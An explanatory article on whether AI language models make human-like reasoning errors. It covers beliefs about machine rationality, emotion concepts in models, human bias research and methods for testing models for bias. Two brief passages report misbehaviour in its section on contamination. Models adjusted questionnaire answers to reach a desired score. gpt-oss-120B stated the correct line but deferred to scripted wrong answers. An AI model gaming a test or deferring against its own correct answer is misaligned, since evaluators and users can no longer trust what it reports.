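# Do AI systems make human-like reasoning errors, and does having no emotions protect them?

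## Why would anyone expect a machine without emotions to reason without bias?

A large language model is a computer system that produces text one piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to look things up, but also to ask questions that take judgement to answer well, such as how likely an illness is or whether to take a job.

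Human judgement has well-known faults. Psychologists have spent half a century documenting them: people misjudge probabilities, stick with opinions after the evidence has turned, and feel surer of their answers than they should. A popular explanation blames feeling. Fear or pride gets in the way of reason, so a machine that has neither ought to reason better. Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

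1. Errors of reasoning come from emotion.
2. AI models have no emotions.
3. Therefore AI models are free of these errors.

(An AI model is any trained machine learning system, though most of the evidence on this question comes from large language models.)

The argument works only if the first premise means that emotion causes all of the errors. If emotion causes only some of them, a machine without emotions would avoid those but be as prone as anyone to the rest. If AI models do turn out to make the errors, at least one premise is false, but we can't tell which from the errors alone. People may make those errors for reasons that have little to do with feeling, as psychologists think is true of many biases, or AI models may have something similar enough to emotion to cause the same errors.

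### How strongly people expect it

Many people accept the argument's conclusion, even if few would spell out the steps. For *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), researchers at University College Dublin asked 100 people what drives a decision-maker, on a scale from 1 ("feeling") to 9 ("reason"). Half rated a typical person, who scored 4.33 on average, slightly toward feeling. The other half rated AI, which scored 8.35. Because that scale doesn't let anyone rate a decision-maker high on both, the researchers had another 101 people rate reliance on reason and reliance on feeling separately, for both people and AI. The two still differed widely, with feeling minus reason coming to 1.68 for people and −5.78 for AI, where −8 was the lowest possible score.

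The belief also seems to change what people do. In a third study, participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the offer is refused, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse lopsided ones. Participants who thought they were facing an AI came closer to the money-maximising strategy than those who thought they were facing a human, and their belief that AI is rational statistically accounted for the difference.

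*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* points to two sources for the belief. One is fiction, whose robots have no emotions or can't handle the ones they acquire. The other is a standard textbook definition of an AI agent as a system that selects whichever action it expects to do best on some measure. That definition describes a design goal and isn't evidence that any particular system meets it.

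The "machine heuristic" is communication researchers' term for the mental shortcut of assuming that automated systems perform better than humans. *Machine heuristic* (2024) presents a questionnaire for measuring it, developed through three surveys of 1,129 people in total. The labels people attach to machines include "expert" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous". In an earlier experiment at Penn State, people who trusted machines were more willing to give their credit card number to a computerised travel agent than to a human one, while people without that trust showed no such preference.

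People can expect an AI to be more impartial than a human and still prefer the human. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human resources manager decides and one where an AI does. On a slider from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average answer was 4.18. Yet 76.7% wanted the human to decide on their own application, and one participant complained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". On average, participants also thought they had better odds of getting the job if the human decided.

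Experts can share this intuition, at least about how machines ought to behave. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji said it "should not" matter to a machine whether it chose a task freely or was ordered to do it. She was commenting after an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o did respond differently in the two cases. Banaji also recalled asking an earlier version of ChatGPT about its implicit biases. Its reply described the model as a rational system that biases in human data might limit.

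These studies show that people see AI as rational and impartial, but they are weaker evidence of why. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they expect AI to be free of error because it has no feelings. But a scale that runs from "feeling" to "reason" suggests that the researchers, and probably the participants, found it natural to treat the two as opposites.

### How developers build a language model

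People trust a pocket calculator's arithmetic because engineers wrote the rules of arithmetic into it. A language model's abilities come from examples instead of hand-written rules for good reasoning. Developers start with a large neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weight. The training procedure adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

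The first stage is *pretraining*. Developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and train it to predict what comes next. Given the opening of a sentence, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the weights so that the piece that actually came next would have had a higher probability. After weeks or months of training on billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model that can continue almost any text plausibly. The procedure rewards matching what people wrote, including their mistakes, and has no separate reward for truth or sound logic.

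*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. One common version rewards answers that people prefer. Another, suited to mathematics and code, rewards answers that a check shows to be correct. The two methods can reward different answers, since people sometimes prefer a wrong one.

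In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare the assistant to a character in a novel and the model to its author. Developers can train the character to be helpful and honest, but they can't specify how it should behave in every situation, and the model fills the gaps with what it learned about human behaviour in pretraining. If this comparison is right, an AI assistant's even tone is part of the character and is poor evidence about how the model arrives at its answers.

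A *reasoning model* is further trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light, which lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without this training immediately answers "sugar cube" and then defends the answer line by line. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares how well each fits, and correctly chooses the coffee bean. The sugar cube answer looks like a human mistake, a quick guess defended afterwards, but no one would blame it on emotion. Longer working uses more computing power for each answer and can digress or repeat itself.

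### Standards, biases and noise

To call an answer an error, a researcher needs a *normative standard*, a rule that fixes the correct answer. Baron (2012) argues in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* that the study of judgement exists to improve judgement, which nobody can do without criteria for what a good judgement is. The usual standards are logic, probability theory and versions of utility theory, which concerns how to choose between options given the value and likelihood of their outcomes. Baron covers these standards at length in the textbook *Thinking and Deciding*.

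Some standards require only consistency, whatever the facts of the case. Probability theory requires that the chance of rain and the chance of no rain add up to 100%. A forecaster who puts the first at 70% and the second at 50% has made an error whether or not it rains. Similarly, two wordings of the same question should get the same answer.

A *cognitive bias* is an error that departs from the normative standard in a predictable direction. *Noise* is unsystematic variation between answers to the same question. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) explains the difference with a bathroom scale, which is biased if its readings are too high on average and noisy if it gives different readings to someone who steps on it several times in a row.

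Suppose four defendants have committed the same offence in the same circumstances, and the right sentence is seven years. Judge A gives all four of them nine years. Judge B gives five, nine, five and nine. Judge A is biased but not noisy, because every sentence is two years too long. Judge B's sentences are also two years off, but the errors vary and average out to zero, so they are noise rather than bias. The two judges do equally badly on the usual measure, the average squared error. It equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, which is 2² + 0 for Judge A and 0 + 2² for Judge B.

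Real judges show plenty of noise. Kahneman and colleagues describe a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. Mood, fatigue and even the weather contribute to this kind of noise, but the reported effects are modest. The largest source is usually differences in how people weigh the same features of a case.

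An AI model is like Judge B if it gives different answers when asked the same question again, and current models do this. So one wrong answer is weak evidence of bias. To show that a model is biased rather than noisy, researchers need many answers that lean the same way.

In everyday speech, "bias" often means prejudice against a social group, such as discrimination against women in hiring, rather than an error in reasoning. AI models can be prejudiced too, but a separate literature covers that. People who expect machines to be objective tend to confuse the two. In the hiring study by Claudy and colleagues, some of the people who preferred the AI said they wanted a decision that ignored their gender and appearance. They hoped to avoid prejudice, which is a separate matter from whether the AI would estimate a probability correctly.

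### What "emotion" can mean for an AI model

The second premise is that AI models have no emotions. How obvious this is depends on what counts as an emotion.

*Felt emotion* is the conscious experience of an emotion, such as what it is like to be afraid. This is probably what most people mean when they deny that a machine has emotions. A *functional emotion* is an internal state that affects behaviour somewhat as an emotion would, whether or not the system feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term for patterns of behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They report that these representations influence the model's output, but state that this doesn't imply subjective experience.

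A system can also know a good deal about emotion words, such as which situations go with grief and what angry people tend to write, without having anything that anyone would call an emotion. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, showed this with static word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers recording which words each word tends to appear near in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the numbers for all the words in a short story, ignoring their order, and used the result to sort stories by which of twelve emotions a character was feeling. The stories did not name the emotion, but given one story about a particular emotion and one about another, the method ranked the right one higher about 84 to 88% of the time. An average of word statistics has no inner life and makes no decisions, so being able to read an emotion off a model's internal activity is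 weak evidence that the model has one. This comparison does not apply to experiments in which researchers alter the internal activity and the model's behaviour changes.

Scholars disagree about where knowledge of emotions ends and functional emotion begins. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that Anthropic's label claims too much. On their account, emotions interpret a situation in light of what matters to the individual and reorganise how the individual processes everything else. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions, and lasts long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour. Goldenberg and Gross find partial evidence of this kind of interpretation in Claude but little of this kind of reorganisation, and they think the Anthropic team has mostly found learned concepts of emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026)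 similarly argues that the best current evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Goldenberg and Gross do not require conscious feeling or a body. They accept that a crowd under threat can have a collective fear because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up.

The argument's first premise is that emotion causes errors in judgement, for example by making a risk seem larger or an unwelcome fact easier to dismiss. Any internal state with the same effects would produce the same errors, whether or not it was felt. The second premise therefore has to be that AI models lack functional emotion. A lack of felt emotion would be enough only if the feeling itself caused the errors and nothing unfelt could have the same effect, and people who find the second premise obvious have rarely argued for that.

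For this purpose, the standard is also lower than the one Goldenberg and Gross set, because a state could bias an estimate or a choice without coming close to reorganising a model's whole processing.

Any model that has read a few million novels and forum posts will know emotion words. That alone doesn't seem to undermine the argument that a machine without emotions would reason without bias, because it's possible to know how frightened people behave and still reason calmly. The problem is that a language model learned in pretraining to continue a frightened person's story with the choices a frightened person would make, and the same network, with the same knowledge, later writes the assistant's answers.

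## Which human reasoning errors depend on emotion?

Tversky and Kahneman, the two psychologists who did most to found the modern study of biased judgement, didn't think emotion caused the biases they had found. Their 1973 report for the US Office of Naval Research, *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (a version of which appeared in *Science* in 1974), lists thirteen common errors in estimating probabilities and quantities, and calls them "distinct from the better-known intrusions of emotional and motivational factors". They claimed that people would make these errors even without wishful thinking, because they use mental shortcuts, or *heuristics*, to estimate what they can't calculate.

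Tversky and Kahneman compare this to judging distance by eye. Nearby hills usually have sharper outlines, so people use sharpness to judge how far away a hill is. They therefore overestimate the distance in haze and underestimate it on very clear days. Knowing about the effect doesn't make the hill look any different. The error comes from relying on sharpness, so there is no need to explain it by the observer's mood.

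### Three shortcuts

*Representativeness* means judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. In one experiment, participants read short descriptions of people, supposedly picked at random from a group of 100 professionals, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants believed that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, while others believed the reverse.

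The different proportions should have made a large difference to the answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone is an engineer equal the odds before reading the description, multiplied by how much better the description fits an engineer than a lawyer. That fit is the same for both groups, so the first group's odds should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second group's. But the two groups gave practically the same answers. One description, of a capable 30-year-old married man whose colleagues liked him, contained no clue to his profession, and both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. When participants had no description at all, they correctly answered 70% or 30%, so they knew how to use the proportions but stopped using them when given a few useless facts.

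People who judge by resemblance also neglect sample size. Tversky and Kahneman asked students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Most said the numbers would be about the same. The right answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples tend to stray further from 50%.

They give the same explanation for the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that black is due after a long run of red at roulette. A sequence with some black in it looks more like what a fair wheel produces, so people expect the next spins to restore the balance, although earlier spins don't affect later ones.

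*Availability* means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people think more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter. The reverse is true, but it's much easier to recall words by their first letter.

The third shortcut is to start from an initial number and adjust it. People usually adjust too little, so their answer stays too close to the starting point, an error called *anchoring*. To demonstrate this, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first decided whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group given 10 and 45% in the group given 65.

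An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, so the first few steps gave a smaller product, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman think anchoring also explains why people give too narrow a range for an unknown quantity.

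Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect or help with the question about the letter "r", and a $1 bonus did not help with the question about the hospitals. Lack of effort is therefore a poor explanation for these errors. Wishful thinking is also unlikely, since few people would hope for a particular answer to a question about the percentage of African countries in the UN. But people who are offered money still have emotions, so these results don't show whether the errors depend on emotion. Testing people whose emotions don't work normally would be a better way to find out.

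### Patients with blunted emotions

Damage to several brain regions dulls emotional reactions. The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, helps people notice threats. The insula tracks the state of the body, such as a racing heart. The orbitofrontal or ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the lower front of the brain, helps emotions influence decisions. If an error depends on emotion, patients with damage to these regions should make it less often.

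Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, tested this with an investment game. Each player began with $20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could keep a dollar or stake it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50. A staked dollar returned $1.25 on average, so a player who wanted to make money should have staked one every round. Doing so left only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than the original $20.

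| Group | People | Rounds invested | Rounds invested after a loss | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion regions | 15 | 83.7% | 85.2% | $25.70 |
| Healthy | 19 | 57.6% | 40.5% | $22.80 |
| Damage elsewhere in the brain | 7 | 60.7% | 37.1% | $20.07 |

The patients with damage to emotion regions invested more and earned more. Healthy players often held back after losing a dollar, although the coin was no worse than before, while these patients carried on as usual, which may explain the difference. The share of rounds invested is a better measure than earnings, which depend on luck with the coin. For example, the patients with damage elsewhere invested slightly more than the healthy players but ended up with less money.

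Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara (2005), in *The dark side of emotion in decision-making*, argue that the healthy players had not simply miscalculated what the bet was worth. Players who had miscalculated would have invested too little from the first round, but the healthy players started near the best strategy and became more cautious as the game continued. The same paper reports that 32 people near the end of treatment for drug or alcohol dependence, which earlier research had linked to abnormal emotional processing, invested in 80.9% of rounds. Its results for 12 patients with brain damage and 19 healthy people are probably not a second confirmation, because they seem to come from the same people as in the other paper. The healthy people's percentages match to the decimal, and the patients have the same mix of injuries as 12 of the original 15.

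Older evidence suggests that losing emotion makes decisions worse. *The framing effect and skin conductance responses* (Ring, 2015) describes the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game for which the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleague Antoine Bechara are known. Both also worked on the investment study. Players choose cards from four decks and have to find out which two make money on average and which two lose it. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks. They also begin to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad one, which electrodes on the skin can detect, and this happens before they can put the rule into words. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage don't sweat in advance and don't settle on a good strategy, even though some of them can name the good decks by the end.

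Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. A somatic marker is an emotional signal, conscious or not, that a person has learned from experience to associate with an expected outcome. A negative marker works as an alarm and a positive one as an incentive. On this view, explicit reasoning is not enough to choose well, because people without these markers may know which option is bad and take it anyway.

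All 15 patients who did well in the investment game had done badly at the card game. Shiv and colleagues point out that players knew the odds of the coin but not those of the decks, and they leave open whether the brain handles the two situations differently. A simpler explanation also fits. The patients may react less to losses in both games, which helps when the bet is good and hurts when it is bad. If tails had paid $1.50 instead of $2.50, a staked dollar would have been worth 75 cents on average, and the players who kept investing after every loss would have been making the mistake. The investment game is decent evidence that emotion makes people too cautious about certain bets, but much weaker evidence that people with less emotion reason better.

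### Loss aversion, framing and the gambler's fallacy

Most people would turn down a 50–50 chance to win $200 or lose $150, although on average the bet makes money. Psychologists attribute this to *loss aversion*, a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains of the same size. In *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (2010), De Martino and colleagues offered a series of gambles to two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Both showed far less loss aversion than similar people without the damage. They responded normally to changes in a gamble's risk and average payoff, so they still cared about money and could compare bets.

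Evidence from healthy people is divided. Canessa and Motterlini (2013), in *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion*, mention a 2007 brain-imaging study that found no involvement of the amygdala or the insula. But they also mention a study in which regulating their emotions reduced both people's loss aversion and their amygdala's response to losses. *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion* describes the role of the two regions as still under debate. The emotion regulation result seems to deserve more weight than an absence of visible activity on a scan, because people's choices changed after their emotional response was changed.

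The *framing effect* is a change in people's choices when only the wording of the options changes. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) tested 20 healthy women and a pair of 34-year-old twin sisters with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain. They gave participants an amount such as €50, then a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. They described the sure option as keeping €10 in half of the trials, and described the same option as losing €40 in the other half.

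The healthy women gambled 22.6 percentage points more often when the sure option was worded as a loss. The difference was 15 points for one twin and 18 for the other, somewhat smaller than average but well within the normal range. The twins also gambled more overall, under both wordings, than an estimated nine out of ten healthy people would, but with only two patients this difference wasn't statistically significant.

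The result surprised the researchers, because two earlier imaging studies had found that amygdala activity varied with the framing effect. The amygdala may respond to the wording without influencing the choice, or other regions may have taken over its role as the twins grew up, since people with this disease have it from birth.

Other evidence on framing is inconclusive. According to Kroker, Wyczesany and colleagues (2022), in *Noninvasive stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex modulates rationality of human decision-making*, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex show a larger framing effect than healthy people. If damage to an emotion region simply removed emotional errors, the effect should be smaller. In their own experiment, healthy volunteers showed a smaller framing effect after a weak current that excites the region than after one that inhibits it. One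 possible explanation is that the region helps restrain emotional reactions as well as taking part in them.

Ring found that framing affects how much people sweat while waiting for a possible electric shock. Forty students sweated more after reading the chance of getting the shock than after reading the equivalent chance of not getting it. They had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether the emotional reaction changes people's choices. Experiments that alter people's mood should help answer that, but the ones Ring reviews conflict. In one, happy participants showed a larger framing effect than sad ones, and in another the effect disappeared in a pleasant emotional context.

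Tversky and Kahneman attributed the gambler's fallacy to representativeness, but it is the hardest case for their account. In *Damage to insula abolishes cognitive distortions during simulated gambling*, Clark, Studer and colleagues (2014) had people guess red or blue on 90 spins of a simulated roulette wheel. Healthy people and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or the amygdala became less likely to choose a colour as its run grew longer. After a run of three to five, these two patient groups chose the same colour again 14 and 16 percentage points less often than after a run of one or two. Patients with damage to the insula chose it 9 points more often.

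This comparison included only six insula patients, and their scores varied enough that the lean in the other direction could easily be chance. The difference between them and the other patients is less likely to be chance, but it doesn't show that they understood randomness better. Clark and colleagues suggest that the insula may pass on the bodily excitement of gambling, but they also note that it helps to predict risk, and that nobody knows whether these two functions are separate. If they are, damage to the insula could remove the fallacy without involving emotion. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that people with statistical training easily avoid this error, which is easier to explain if a mistaken belief about chance is at least part of the cause.

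Clark and colleagues also tested the *illusion of control*, in which people feel they have some influence over pure chance. Participants playing a simulated slot machine thought they were more likely to win when they, rather than the computer, had picked the symbol. Every group showed this effect, including the patients with damage to the insula.

The investment study included only three patients with amygdala damage, and the studies of loss aversion and framing included only two each. Strokes and infections also rarely destroy exactly the region a researcher wants to study. Even when they do, losing a region involved in emotion doesn't necessarily remove emotion. Talmi and colleagues mention a woman with amygdala damage on both sides whose diary recorded positive and negative feelings as often and as strongly as other people's. So an error may still depend on emotion even if it persists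 after amygdala damage, and if it disappears, it may have depended on something else the amygdala does.

### Errors without any feeling

Another way to find out whether an error needs emotion is to look for it in a task that plainly involves none. The *conjunction fallacy* is judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. That can't be right, because every day that is both icy and frosty, for example, is an icy day. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words on four pages of a novel end in "ing", and how many have "n" as their second-to-last letter. People gave a higher number for "ing", although every word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter.

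Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose a procedure that would produce this fallacy. In their account, people estimate an event's probability by recalling or imagining some cases and counting those in which the event happens. They could report the raw share of such cases, but this is unwise if they have only a few. Someone who remembers only one throw at a coconut shy, which knocked the coconut off, would have to conclude that every throw succeeds.

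The procedure instead starts from a prior, a spread of belief over all the possible probabilities, and updates it on the cases by Bayes' rule. With the kind of prior that Zhu and colleagues use, this amounts to adding b imaginary cases in which the event happened and b in which it didn't. With b = 1, the estimate after one successful throw is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. More generally, if the underlying probability is p, the average estimate is

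(Np + b)/(N + 2b)

This formula pulls every estimate toward 50%, and the pull is stronger when N is small.

The imaginary cases make the estimates biased but also less noisy, which can reduce the average error. For example, if N = 10, b = 1 and every value of p is equally likely, the average squared error (the measure used earlier for the two judges) is 0.0167 for the raw share and 0.0139 with the imaginary cases. The adjustment still makes the estimate worse for very rare or very common events, which is where the fallacy comes from.

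Say that a town has ice on 5% of days, and both ice and frost on 4%. Judging whether a day was icy takes one check per remembered day, while judging whether it was both takes two. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that people get through fewer cases when they judge a conjunction. Suppose that someone recalls 10 days for the first question and 4 for the second, with b = 1:

- Ice: (10 × 0.05 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.125
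- Ice and frost: (4 × 0.04 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.193

On average, this person thinks ice with frost is more likely than ice, only because the smaller sample pulled the estimate for ice with frost further toward 0.5. If both samples had 10 days, that estimate would be 0.117 and the ordering would be correct.

A rival model by the researchers Fintan Costello and Paul Watts gives exactly the same averages by a different route. In their model people report the raw share, but sometimes misremember a case, so that an icy day counts as ice-free or the reverse. Rare events have far more non-cases to misremember, so random slips push their estimates up. A misreading rate of 1 in 12 for ice and 1 in 6 for ice with frost reproduces the two numbers above. (Zhu and colleagues found that their own model did better on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given ice.)

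Neither model proves that people commit the fallacy this way, and the word-counting example may be due more to the availability heuristic. But a few lines of code can carry out either procedure, so the conjunction fallacy doesn't require emotion.

Living things with little or no nervous system also make errors of choice. The *decoy effect* is a shift in preference between two options caused by adding a third, inferior one. For example, adding an overpriced small popcorn can make the large one more attractive. This shift violates independence from irrelevant alternatives, a standard rule of rational choice under which an option that nobody wants should not affect how people rank the others.

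Latty and Beekman (2011) found irrational choices in *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled slime mould with no neurons. As Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* explains, starved slime moulds chose the more attractive of two foods much more often when a third food, worse than both, was also present. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports similar choices in a tiny worm and traces them to the way one smell changes the response to another within single sensory neurons.

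However, simple systems don't always show the decoy effect. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that *Temnothorax* ant colonies avoid it in some situations when choosing a nest. People may also fall for decoys for different reasons than simple systems do. The slime mould result shows only that a system without feelings can make errors because it compares its options with one another.

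### Sorting the errors

| Error | Evidence that it depends on emotion | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Much weaker in two patients without a working amygdala (De Martino and colleagues); weaker when people regulate their emotions | Some brain scans show no activity in emotion regions |
| Holding back from good bets after a loss | Absent in 15 patients with damage to emotion regions (Shiv and colleagues) | None here |
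| Gambler's fallacy | Absent in six patients with insula damage (Clark and colleagues) | Present after amygdala or prefrontal damage; statistical training helps |
| Framing effect | Stronger bodily reactions to negative wording (Ring) | Present in two patients without a working amygdala (Talmi and colleagues) |
| Illusion of control | None here | Present in all groups of patients |
| Neglect of proportions and sample size, availability errors, anchoring | None here | A shortcut is enough to explain them (Tversky and Kahneman) |
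| Conjunction fallacy | None here | A sampling procedure produces it (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Decoy effect | None here | Slime moulds show it |

The evidence that errors depend on emotion is strongest for errors in deciding whether to take a risk, especially excessive caution about losses. It is weakest for errors in estimating how likely or how large something is, with the gambler's fallacy as the main exception. Anchoring and the errors near it in the table can be explained well without emotion, but that is less direct evidence against a role for emotion than a test on patients.

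If this sorting is roughly right, a machine with nothing like emotion should show less loss aversion than people do. There is no similar reason to expect it to avoid anchoring or to take account of base rates, such as the number of engineers in the group.

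## How do researchers test an AI model for a human bias?

Researchers test a model for a human bias by asking it two versions of a question that ought to get the same answer, doing this many times, and measuring how far the answers differ. A single answer would tell them very little. For example, a researcher could test for anchoring by giving the model a number from a wheel of fortune and asking it about African countries in the United Nations, but the answer might be noise, and the model has probably read about the experiment.

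### Two versions of one question

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used this paired-prompt design to build 30,000 tests of 30 biases. In one test of anchoring, the model plays a marketing manager who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The control version just asks which level the manager chooses. The treatment version first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" and is otherwise the same. A model that isn't influenced by the 87% figure should choose the same level both times.

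Researchers give the model the two versions in separate conversations, because a model that saw both could make its answers match. They repeat the comparison because chatbots normally pick each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most probable piece every time, which removes most of the random variation but also hides how much the answers ordinary users get would vary. Malberg and colleagues set the temperature to zero and varied the test instead by using 200 different management scenarios.

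The average difference between the two versions is the measure of bias. As a check, Malberg and colleagues tested a program that chose options at random. It scored about zero because random answers don't favour either direction, so a low score is not proof of good judgement. The smallest model they tested, with a billion adjustable weights, showed surprisingly little bias on average but failed to choose any option in 33% of tests.

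### The anchoring index

Anchoring experiments on people usually ask two questions, as the wheel-of-fortune experiment did. *Anchoring Revisited* gives the example of asking whether the Eiffel Tower is higher or lower than a given number of metres, and then how tall it is.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, adapted this for AI models. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. The measure of the shift is

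anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms turn ratios into distances, so an answer that is 1.5 times too large counts as being just as far off as one that is 1.5 times too small.

Suppose the true value is 100, so the anchors are 150 and 66.7, and a model answers 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one. The numerator is 4.70 − 4.55, or about 0.147, and the denominator is 5.01 − 4.20, or about 0.81, so the index is about 0.18.

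An index of 0 means the choice of anchor made no difference. An index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors, as happens when a model just repeats the number in the prompt. The index doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that answered 300 both times would score 0 whether or not 300 was correct. For comparison, the median estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment give an index of 0.31.

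### Models that have read the experiment

Pretraining data includes many descriptions of famous psychology experiments and their results. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it can distort a test in either direction. A model that has memorized a puzzle's solution will look more rational than it is, while one that has memorized how people answered may repeat their mistake. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models could accurately reproduce items from widely used psychological questionnaires, apply the scoring, and adjust their answers to reach a desired score.

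Researchers usually fix this by keeping the structure of a problem and changing its content. For example, in the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley to save several people, but doing so kills another person. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) retells this problem as an aeroplane crash. Most models' answers to the new version were inconsistent with their answers to the classic wording.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) combined this with a second change, naming the experiment in some prompts but not in others. One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which a participant says which of three lines matches another line after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the group in over a third of such trials. In Bose's version, the model saw scripted wrong answers from other AI agents before answering.

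When the prompt presented the Asch conformity test as a routine task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group. When the prompt called it a replication of the Asch experiment, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials with the textbook lines and 39.2% with strings of invented symbols. In some of these answers, it stated the correct line and then deferred to the group anyway. Two Llama models from Meta hardly ever conformed under either prompt. A researcher who had tested gpt-oss-120B only with the prompt naming Asch would have reported far more conformity than people show. It seems more likely that the model was reproducing the experiment's famous result, or treating the name as an instruction, than that it was yielding to the group.

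New test questions are only a partial solution. Outside researchers usually can't check what was in a model's training text, and even a model that hasn't seen the specific questions may have learned that participants in such experiments get things wrong. Published questions can also end up in later training text, so Malberg and colleagues ask people not to train models on theirs.

### Options and their order

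Multiple-choice answers are easy to score in bulk, which let Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, analyse 2.8 million responses from 45 models. But the order of the options can affect which one a model chooses. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three models answering opinion questions chose the first option 77 to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Researchers could mistake this habit for a cognitive bias when the first option is the biased answer, or for good reasoning when it is the correct one.

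Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements don't hold up.

Researchers disagree about whether models mainly favour an option's position or its label, according to *GYROval* (2026), and telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove this bias. In either case, researchers can correct for it by presenting each question with its options in different orders and averaging the results, or avoid it by asking for a number with no options, as Jhang did.

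The order of the answer options can change a model's responses to individual questions even when it barely affects the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) put the options of every question in three different orders. Using only one order would have changed the overall rate at which the model declined to answer by 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of the questions, the order alone determined whether the model answered or declined.

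### Anchors worth ignoring and anchors worth using

The human anchoring error is to be swayed by an irrelevant number despite knowing something about the answer. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B two sets of questions, neither of which tests for this error. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for general-knowledge questions. A model that can recall the height of the Eiffel Tower has no reason to use an anchor, so an index of 0 on that question shows only that it can recall the answer. The median index was between 0.90 and 1.01 for questions about invented quantities. The prompt contains the only information about these quantities, so repeating the anchor is arguably sensible.

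Good test questions are therefore ones the model can partly answer, and these are getting harder to find. Jhang screened for questions the models could already answer, and as a result dropped the planned anchoring tests for a GPT-6.1 model and for both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

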